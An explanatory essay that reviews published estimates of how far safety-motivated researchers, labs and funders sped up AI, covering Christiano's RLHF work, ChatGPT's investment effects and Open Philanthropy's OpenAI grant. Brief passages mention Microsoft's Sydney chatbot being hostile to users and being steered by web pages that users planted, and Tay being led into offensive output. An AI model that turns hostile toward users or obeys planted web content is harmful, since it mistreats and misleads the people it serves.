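# Published Estimates of How Far Safety-Focused Labs, Funders and Researchers Sped Up AI

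## What the estimates try to measure

Since 2010, some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have founded, funded or staffed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of them have published guesses at how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Powerful AI here means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The guesses range from a few days to more than a decade, and most come from forum discussions in 2023.

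Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A commenter on that post judged that powerful AI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released its chatbot, ChatGPT. A commenter on Habryka and Pace (2023), *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, put the speed-up at around five years "in expectation". That discussion was about the whole community around AI safety, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument took place.

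The three estimates range from a few days to five years, but they could all be correct because they cover different things. Christiano's covers one researcher, the estimate in weeks covers one product release, and the estimate in years covers everything a community did over a long period.

What they share is a subtraction:

speed-up = (arrival date without the actor) − (actual or expected arrival date)

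If powerful AI is on course for January 2031 but would have come in June 2031 without a certain lab, the lab's speed-up is five months. A negative speed-up means the lab delayed powerful AI. Nobody can observe the date without the lab, and while powerful AI is still in the future, both dates are forecasts. The gap between them can still be estimated, because much of what makes timelines (forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive) uncertain shifts both dates together. Someone unsure whether powerful AI is three years away or fifteen can still have a view on whether one chatbot moved its arrival by weeks or by years.

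"In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. An expected speed-up of five years could mean a near-certain speed-up of about five years, or even odds of ten years and none.

### How concern about safety entered the labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had long put even odds on human-level AI by 2028, and according to a TIME profile, he would bring up both the date and the dangers in job interviews to see how applicants reacted. He later led the company's technical safety team. Alton recounts in *The end is nigh* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was one of the first writers to take superintelligent AI seriously and has persistently warned of its dangers, helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

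Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Elon Musk had tried to buy it himself. The next year Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that they made it a non-profit in response to Google's purchase, because they feared Google's lead would become a monopoly. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in a LessWrong book review, gives a less flattering account. In it, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best developers in a single team, but Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard the company's plans, and then backed a rival.

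Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). The newsletter took the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on the labs, which seems right. Altman gave no number, but the tweet is still a founder's testimony that Yudkowsky's warnings drew people into AI.

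In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on AI risk, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The funder expected the benefit to come mostly from the partnership and its influence on safety and governance, rather than from the money.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, again with safety as a stated motive. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, summed up its plan, with some hostility, as doing a lot of work on making AI more capable in order to earn "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous". Habryka thought the plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without such trust the company only added another competitor to the race. In the same messages, which he and Pace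 published when they closed an office for safety researchers in Berkeley, Habryka wrote that the community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs.

### RLHF, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Several of the estimates concern a technique and two OpenAI systems. GPT-3, released in 2020, is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue whatever text a user gives it. Developers accessed it through a programming interface. It wrote fluently, but it had been trained to continue text rather than to do what a user asks.

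Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, narrows that gap. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from these judgments to predict which answers people will like. Further training then rewards the first model for answers that the second model scores highly, so it produces more of them. The main alternative is imitation, in which people write good answers and the model learns to copy them.

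Christiano worked on RLHF to advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He thought having people judge a model's actions was the simplest plausible starting point, and that researchers could not get far with the harder problems until someone had built the basic version. His group at OpenAI published a first result in 2017. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman lists it among the foundational results of 2017. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano later led the team until he left at the start of 2021.

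In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to a model trained with the safety technique RLHF. It had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a UBS estimate quoted by one commenter on Christiano's post. Some commenters thought RLHF had turned GPT-3 into something people would actually use. Others, including Christiano, thought ChatGPT's success came mostly from the convenient interface, and that training the model by imitation would have worked nearly as well. The share of ChatGPT's effect attributable to safety researchers depends heavily on which view is right.

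### Whose effect, compared with what, on which event

To turn this history into a number, an author has to decide whose effect to measure, what to assume would have happened without them, and which event's timing to compare. Forum comments often leave at least one of these choices unstated.

An estimate can cover a person, a single act, a lab, a funder or a community, and these can overlap. Christiano's work is part of OpenAI's, which is part of what people attribute to the safety community. Separate estimates therefore cannot simply be added up. The overlaps were unusually close in 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Adding an estimate for the funder to one for the lab would count some of the same people's decisions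 twice.

Labs also affect when other labs release products. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby says OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If so, the weeks gained belong in estimates of both OpenAI's effect and Anthropic's, because removing either company would have removed the gain.

The counterfactual is the imagined world without the actor, and authors have a lot of freedom in deciding what it contains. In one version for OpenAI, the company never exists and its researchers leave the field. In another, they spend the same years at Google, at a university or in some other start-up, and much of the work gets done anyway. A third version keeps OpenAI as it was and removes a single decision, such as the release of ChatGPT. The first version will usually give the largest speed-up, but it is also the least realistic,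 since people who have made a career of AI research rarely give it up because one employer is missing.

An actor's replaceability is how far others would have filled the gap. There is some evidence that it was low in the early years. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about starting a company to build it. Hassabis said in a talk that he had known DeepMind would have the field to itself for four or five years, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*. But founders have reason to remember themselves as alone. According to Mallaby, Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, declined to invest more in late 2012 partly because he found the company too mainstream by then. The LessWrong reviewer calls that judgement bizarre.

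By 2022 the field was crowded. That October Altman emailed OpenAI's board proposing to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a smaller company that gave its models away. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the email from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The email suggests that OpenAI was replaceable, since Altman expected a competitor to release a similar model soon. But he also argued that a release would discourage others from putting out similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. If he was right, some labs that OpenAI crowded out would have existed without it, and an estimate that removes OpenAI but leaves everything else in place would overstate how much OpenAI sped up AI.

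Funding raises the same problem. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* thought people were mistaken to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy's help.

The estimates come in units of time because an actor can make a difference by doing something sooner, even if someone else would have done it eventually. If a rival would have produced the same technique eight months later, the speed-up for that technique is eight months. High replaceability makes the speed-up shorter but does not bring it to zero. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that his work must have been neutral, since people would have developed RLHF regardless. The reply in the thread, which seems correct, was that "doing things sooner" matters a lot and is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering.

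The estimates also differ in which event they cover. Some are about the arrival of powerful AI itself, and others are about an earlier milestone, usually the release of ChatGPT. Milestones are easier to work with because the actual date is known, so only the date on which they would otherwise have happened has to be guessed. But people fear powerful AI rather than the milestones, and a chatbot that appears a year early doesn't necessarily bring powerful AI a year closer. Getting from one figure to the other takes a further assumption. In the footnote where Christiano gave his figure of a few days for powerful AI, he also spoke of a week for "a ChatGPT-style wakeup", the moment when the wider world notices what AI can do.

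### Why anyone counts the months

The people who make these estimates mostly believe that making powerful AI safe is an unsolved research problem that has to be solved before such AI arrives. On that view, a speed-up is harmful because it leaves researchers less time to solve the problem. Habryka wrote that humanity's chances of survival "do go up a good amount with more time". The estimated speed-up is then weighed against whatever the actor did for safety. A useful alignment technique would easily justify a speed-up of a few days, but a speed-up of five years might outweigh a great deal of good research.

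The harm from a speed-up also depends on when the lost weeks would have come. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are already close to dangerous. If so, losing a week early on, when few people were working on the problem and there was little to experiment with, would do much less harm than losing one near the end. He noted that in 2018 not much was happening per week that would have reduced the risk, and he thought an earlier wake-up might well be a good thing. So two people can agree on the length of a speed-up and still disagree about how much harm it did, or whether it did any.

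Some people want AI sooner. Altman, writing for OpenAI, defends releasing early versions so that people can form intuitions about the technology and society can adapt alongside it. Hassabis told the audience in London that AI could tackle disease and the climate crisis, although he also spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race. Someone who shares the hope but not the worry would count a month's speed-up as a benefit, because they would expect cures a month sooner.

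## Estimating one researcher's effect from a share of the work

The simplest way to estimate a speed-up is to judge how much faster the whole field moved because of one person, then multiply by the length of time they worked in it:

speed-up = (fraction by which the person sped up progress) × (length of the period)

Suppose a researcher makes AI progress 1% faster for ten years. Without her, the same progress would have taken five weeks longer. The calculation is simple, but nobody can measure the percentage, so an author has to guess it from the size of the field, the person's standing in it, and how soon someone else would have done the same work.

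### A few tenths of a percent

Christiano's figure of a few days seems to come from this kind of reasoning. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during those years and perhaps cut timelines by a few days. He called these wild guesses and thought there was room for debate in both directions.

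He showed no calculation, but his figures are consistent. Four years is 1,461 days, so 0.2% is 2.9 days and 0.3% is 4.4 days. Even 0.5% would be only about a week.

The ranking is plausible too. If Christiano was 50th, the 49 people above him each contributed at least as much as he did, so the top 50 together sped up progress by at least 10 to 15%, which isn't absurd for the leading people in a young field. But individual shares don't have to add up to 100%, because each one compares the real world with a world missing one person. A commenter on the post gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. The company wouldn't exist without either one, so their separate effects add up to twice the company's effect.

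A few tenths of a percent is a large share for one person. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that at least 100,000 people were researching machine learning. With 100,000 researchers, an equal share would be 0.001% each, so Christiano was crediting himself with 200 to 300 times the average. Even if the field was half as large in his OpenAI years, he was claiming 100 to 150 times the average.

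He accepted this. The original post, from January 2023, argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He added the footnote long afterwards because readers had interpreted the post in very different ways. In it, he conceded that a few tenths of a percent was in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to write it off.

The method counts only progress made between 2017 and 2020, and ChatGPT came out almost two years after Christiano left OpenAI. If RLHF helped make ChatGPT popular, and that popularity drew money and people into AI, the estimate leaves out that effect. This is a serious omission for anyone who thinks ChatGPT was the main way RLHF sped up AI.

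The figure may also be too high, because three days of progress at the 2018 pace may take less time to make up later. If the field is then moving three times as fast, researchers could do the missing work in one day.

### Are safety researchers too few to matter?

Christiano argued more broadly that we should expect safety research to add little to AI's general progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and each extra person working on AI at the same time adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this, but thought most people who blamed safety research for speeding up AI hadn't looked at the details realistically.

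He seems to have put numbers on the argument in a comment that month on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The comment is evidently his, since a reply credits its writer with the early work on human feedback. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about making AI more capable, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He estimated that putting an extra 10% of people directly onto capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers crowd one another and so much depends on computing power.

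Christiano's 1% is about 15 days over four years, but safety researchers made up far less than 10% of the field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated one AGI safety researcher for every 300 or so others, and counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400. Scaling the 1% down from a 10% share to one in 300 gives roughly 0.03% for all safety researchers together. That is about half a day over four years, much less than the three or four days Christiano gave himself. So his own estimate can't have come from the general argument, and he must have regarded himself as an exception to it.

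Oliver Habryka's objection is essentially that the exceptions matter most. He pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI. He also thought the community had played a part in founding the leading labs. Together, these points would mean that a small group caused far more progress than expected for its size, because its members were early and worked where it made a difference.

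One commenter went further and claimed that both GPT and RLHF had begun as alignment strategies. Christiano replied that GPT had not. Language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, the type of neural network GPT uses, and Alec Radford at OpenAI had introduced the method of training it on large amounts of text. Neither development was connected to alignment. The commenter checked and agreed.

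But Christiano conceded quite a lot elsewhere. He wrote that the big argument for a negative impact came from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", rather than from RLHF. In the discussion of Altman's interview, he argued that AI researchers had persistently overrated clever ideas and underrated simply paying for larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had accelerated AI, he thought they had done so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He stressed that they did this on purpose, expecting a big advance in capabilities.

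This resolves much of the disagreement. Christiano's argument from small numbers is convincing for the accidental by-products of safety research, but not for people who care about safety and deliberately set out to build a bigger model, because they are trying to speed up AI. His footnote covers both kinds of work, which may be why he put himself so far above the average.

It is harder to say how replaceable the work on RLHF was. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture, traces the idea back to TAMER, a 2008 system by Knox and Stone that learned from people's scores of its actions. Yet Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. Since few researchers had taken up the idea in nine years, it could easily have taken a few more years to catch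 on without this work.

Christiano answered that people would have taken up RLHF once it became commercially important. His example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3 did well. Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good by himself. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted that, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. But Habryka was right that Schulman is a poor test of what people outside this circle would have done. A better test would be an RLHF team at a lab with no ties to Christiano, and Habryka knew of none.

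### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had shortened timelines by 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. On those figures, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano was only one of the people who developed RLHF, but this estimate is still around ten times the effect he claimed for all his work at OpenAI. Christiano thought imitating examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF.

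The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both built on GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. According to commenters who cited OpenAI's model index, the company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model answers that reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using RLHF, with a second model supplying the rewards.

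Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. A commenter who had used the models most days for a year agreed. For their purposes, the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002, which they could simply tell what to do, while the original GPT-3 had to be coaxed. Another commenter, by contrast, had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its conversation unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly felt that it was much better.

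These are impressions, and the comparison has several flaws:

- The jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 included a stronger underlying model as well as different training, so the improvement that users noticed wasn't all due to imitation.
- OpenAI may have used different data for text-davinci-003, or made other changes at the same time.
- ChatGPT seemed able to keep track of a longer conversation, which commenters did not think had anything to do with RLHF.

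A bigger problem is that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. Some commenters argued that its training counted as a kind of reinforcement learning. One asked whether the highly rated answers it imitated had come from an earlier model trained with RLHF. If they had, text-davinci-002 depended on RLHF research, and its quality is weak evidence of how good models would have been without that research. The comparison does suggest that the final reinforcement-learning step added only a little to the quality of ordinary answers.

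Altman gave some support to the view that the interface mattered most. In the interview transcript, he said that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT's model to developers for about ten months before making ChatGPT, and had kept urging people to build a chat product with it. "The pieces were there for a while," he said. One commenter assumed that he meant text-davinci-002. If so, a model without full RLHF was available for most of 2022 and nobody built a hit product with it. This could mean that the model wasn't good enough, but OpenAI's rules could also explain it. Another commenter pointed out that they had forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots for a long time.

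Habryka thought better evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its hostility to users. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI closely, guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations, without RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and argued in the same thread that, if Gwern was right, RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product.

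The reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, did not. Neither of those had used RLHF, so the repetition looked like a sign of poor data rather than a lack of RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but was somewhat sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation and no RLHF, it would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT did. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages to steer its behaviour, a kind of attack ChatGPT did not face. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because the argument relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained it and because it differed from ChatGPT in so many other ways.

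One commenter, who called the idea "pretty uninformed", suggested that RLHF only modestly affects the quality of a model's good answers and has a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. This would explain most of what people saw, though that claim goes beyond the evidence.

Tests on ordinary questions would show little gain, as they did with text-davinci-003, but a chatbot open to millions of mischievous users would improve a lot. Companies also decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how rarely it embarrasses them. If the suggestion is right, Christiano was right about why the public liked ChatGPT, and Habryka was right that RLHF made it easier to sell.

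Michael Nielsen went further than Habryka in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" and thought Christiano was only partially facing up to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things, newspapers would still be giving AI only brief mentions on their inside pages.

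That may be true, but Nielsen imagined a ChatGPT with no effective guardrails, whereas Christiano imagined one that OpenAI had trained by imitation, with whatever other fixes its engineers could find. Nielsen's comparison implies a large effect for alignment work as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of RLHF, and weaker still about the effect of one person who helped develop it. In the summary of a later talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) repeated that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, but he gave no estimate there.

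### What Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that RLHF had helped to produce ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had put AI on the front pages, and that billions of dollars must have followed. He asked whether Christiano thought this had been worth it.

Christiano accepted that his work had sped up AI. He said that getting an AI system to do what people want is part of making the technology work, so alignment research contributes to the other harms of AI even as it reduces the risk of AI taking over. He thought slower AI development would be good on balance, and that the burst of attention after ChatGPT had probably been bad when judged only by the acceleration, though he was not sure. He was more definite about RLHF itself. He had expected people to develop it at some point anyway, so his work was "mostly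 a case of acceleration".

He also explained why he thought an early speed-up does less harm than it seems to. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year now, half of the delay, or perhaps two-thirds, would disappear later as researchers caught up on the easy work they had missed. A speed-up should shrink in the same way. If Christiano's three to four days are the time gained by the end of 2020, and they shrink at the same rate, only one or two would be left by the time powerful AI arrives. He may already have allowed for this in his footnote, since he gave the few days as a cut in timelines to powerful AI.

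He weighed those days against the benefits of alignment research, which he thought would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. But in the comments on his post, he had admitted that the early start on RLHF achieved less than he had hoped. It was meant to lead to more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He had expected these methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3. The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models.

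## Turning extra investment into weeks

Christiano's estimate of his own effect leaves out the surge of investment in AI after ChatGPT. He and Habryka argued about it in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, trying to work out how much extra investment ChatGPT had caused, what fraction of all AI investment this was, and how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Christiano at first called Habryka's investment figure "totally unreasonable" but later more or less accepted it. They still disagreed about how to convert it into time.

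### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, on top of what GPT-3 had already done. He thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano doubted that the excitement over ChatGPT had added $10 billion to OpenAI's valuation, let alone brought the company that much money. He thought much of the valuation came from GPT-4 and from other products such as the image generator DALL-E. Habryka answered that he had never meant money going to OpenAI. He expected most of the increase to come from Google moving its own resources into AI and from investment in the rest of the industry. That makes the claim more plausible but harder to check, because we don't know what Google would have spent without ChatGPT.

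Christiano then asked how much investment in AI there was altogether, and how much it varied. Habryka replied with a chain of guesses:

- Total investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion would go to new companies and organisations, and the rest would be spending inside established ones such as Google and Microsoft.
- Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, depending on market conditions and on which products take off.
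- About half of that variation depends on products, which comes to between $50 billion and $125 billion.

On these figures, ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of the product-related variation to be worth $10 billion. Habryka thought that was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years, and even 40% wouldn't have seemed crazy to him. He was treating the variation as a fixed sum to divide among products, but variance doesn't work that way. Christiano had earlier objected that effects of this size would add up to far more than the total, but he pointed out the mistake and noted that correcting it helped Habryka's case.

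The total is the least certain number. Habryka was very unsure of the upper end because he didn't know how much Google, Tesla or governments were investing. Another commenter thought the totals looked inflated and checked them against hiring. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary plus twice that in equipment, each company would be hiring about 55,000 people, when its entire workforce was only around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed about $50 billion for the major companies combined.

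If the total were only $150 billion, with $50 billion from the major companies and $100 billion from new ones, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it, instead of the 2% to 5% that Habryka's totals give. But the $10 billion would then be harder to believe, because it would equal a fifth of the major companies' investment, and Habryka thought much of it came from just one of them.

After seeing the UBS figure of 100 million users, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, which would make it about $15 billion.

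### Two conversions into time

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He thought ChatGPT had also sped up AI in other ways, and he estimated one to four weeks for the release as a whole. He said he hadn't thought about it much.

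Habryka got 8 to 16 weeks from the same $10 billion. He thought much of this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, so it would shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he had "huge uncertainty" about that. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to how hard companies were racing each other.

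The weighting alone would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten. The other five or six weeks would have to come mostly from the small chance of a big effect on racing. A 5% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by two years would be enough, since it adds about five weeks to the average. But nobody can check a probability like that, so a good part of Habryka's figure depends on his intuition about how companies behave. He described his answer as not enormously far from Christiano's, which is fair given how rough both were.

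Both men suspected that the weeks of acceleration mattered less than other effects. Christiano suggested that more people entering the field was probably more important. Habryka worried most about more companies joining the race. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading labs, and he expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to AI.

Another commenter was more hopeful about regulation. Large companies often favour rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and a run of startling AI products might make the public favour regulation too. If regulation followed, ChatGPT would also have slowed AI somewhat. Neither Christiano nor Habryka seems to have subtracted anything for this slowdown.

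### How growth affects the answer

Neither man explained how he converted a percentage into weeks. Christiano said only that the conversion would depend on details such as how fast investment was growing. A simple model, which neither of them used, illustrates why the growth rate matters so much.

Suppose powerful AI arrives once the inputs to AI research, such as money and computing power, reach a certain level, and suppose they grow exponentially at a rate g. If ChatGPT permanently raised them by a fraction f, they are (1 + f) times as high at every later date. They then reach the required level sooner by this many years:

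time saved = ln(1 + f) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The time saved is how long inputs would otherwise have taken to grow by the fraction f. If inputs quadruple every year, an extra 5% puts the field less than two weeks ahead.

For fourfold growth, g is ln 4, or about 1.39. For growth of 50% a year, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The table gives the results for the 2% to 5% that Christiano accepted, and for the 6% to 25% produced by applying Habryka's weighting to that range.

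| Lasting increase in inputs | Time saved if inputs grow fourfold a year | Time saved if inputs grow 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 5% | 1.8 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 6% | 2.2 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| 25% | 8.4 weeks | 28.7 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks would fit inputs that grow about threefold a year. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would require a 24% to 53% increase in inputs if they grow fourfold a year, but only 6% to 13% if they grow 50% a year. Much of their disagreement could therefore come from the growth rate, which neither of them stated.

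Fourfold growth is close to the roughly 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute that Will Aldred cited in a 2023 forum discussion, Remmelt's *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* But Habryka's total included all kinds of AI spending by companies and governments, which surely grew more slowly.

The increase and the growth rate must refer to the same pool of investment. If we count all AI investment, ChatGPT's share is small but the total grows slowly, so the 2% to 5% increase should be paired with 50% growth, which saves 2.5 to 6.3 weeks. If we count mainly money aimed at AGI, ChatGPT's share is larger but the total grows faster, so the 6% to 25% increase should be paired with fourfold growth, which saves 2.2 to 8.4 weeks. The two ranges match closely partly by luck, since 50% is just a round number. Still, two to eight weeks seems reasonable if the increase was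 permanent, and it lies between the two men's estimates.

A temporary increase speeds up AI much less, as Christiano said. Spending 5% more for one year adds 2.6 weeks' worth of spending at that year's pace. If powerful AI is three years away and spending grows by 50% a year, the field will be spending 3.4 times as much by then and will spend that extra amount in about five days. If spending quadruples each year, it will take about seven hours.

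### Would the money have come anyway?

Christiano thought that much of the investment would have come without ChatGPT. He believed ChatGPT impressed people so much because they had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Start-ups working on language models were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

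GPT-4 came out in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought a 5% increase in investment forward by those fifteen weeks, it added about five days' worth of spending. After three years of 50% annual growth in spending, the same amount would cover about a day and a half.

This is a good reason to doubt the higher estimates, but it may go too far. Many people first used GPT-4 through ChatGPT. ChatGPT's underlying model had been available to developers for about ten months before ChatGPT came out and had attracted little attention, so GPT-4 might also have caused less excitement without a popular chat product. The extra investment could then have come a year or more later, rather than fifteen weeks later.

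The model also assumes that 5% more money adds 5% to the inputs that drive progress, but companies can't hire and train good researchers that quickly. Christiano had estimated elsewhere that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%. If extra money is similarly less effective, a 5% increase counts as 1.5%, and at fourfold growth the time saved falls from 1.8 weeks to four days.

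Racing would have the opposite effect, because it could raise the growth rate itself. If competition made inputs grow by 55% a year instead of 50%, powerful AI that had been five years away would arrive about 20 weeks sooner, roughly three times the gain from a single 5% jump at 50% growth. So Habryka had good reason to give racing so much weight, but neither he nor anyone else in the discussion had a way to measure it.

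### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The same method gives a rough figure for the grant of $10 million a year for three years that Open Philanthropy recommended to OpenAI in 2017. If the world invested $10 billion in AI that year, a number used here only for illustration, the grant was 0.1% of the total. A permanent increase of that size would have saved six hours at fourfold annual growth, or 22 hours at 50%. Applying the highest of Habryka's weights, five times, raises the saving to between one and five days.

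The grant was large for OpenAI, however. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. The grant was worth nearly a third of that each year. If OpenAI would otherwise have gone without the money, and if it was already one of the few labs that mattered, then comparing the grant with worldwide investment understates its effect.

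But OpenAI would probably have found the money another way. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy was set up to give away, later discussed this in forum comments, after looking back at messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have held its next fundraising round, and created its for-profit company, earlier than it did in 2019. Or its other early funders might have promised more. In theory, OpenAI could also have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original funders had pledged.

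Moskovitz was "quite skeptical" that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped it had slowed AI down. He could be right, because if the grant let OpenAI delay becoming a for-profit company, it may also have delayed the much larger investments that followed. Moskovitz was defending his own spending, but his account of what OpenAI would have done is plausible.

A commenter objected that frontier research is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. With no other money, $30 million would buy a 26% chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI could already afford 200 draws, 30 more would raise its chances by only 3.5 percentage points, from 86.6% to 90.1%. The commenter accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had plenty of other funding. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. As a board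 member of Vicarious, another AI lab, he had seen it raise several rounds because someone was excited by its story and it had reached some smaller milestones.

Giving OpenAI more money was not the main point of the grant. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership instead. Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy also expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial in itself, but did not discuss in its write-up whether the grant might speed up the arrival of powerful AI.

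Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, which had been promised a billion dollars. He concluded that the endorsement of a funder concerned about safety was worth more to OpenAI than the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

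An endorsement can bring in staff. In the discussion started by Remmelt, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the effect of $30 million was tiny compared with that of the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI, whom he credited with a speed-up of six months to three years. He noted that most of them would have worked there without the grant. But if the grant was responsible for even 1% of their effect, that would be a speed-up of two to eleven days, probably more than the money itself achieved.

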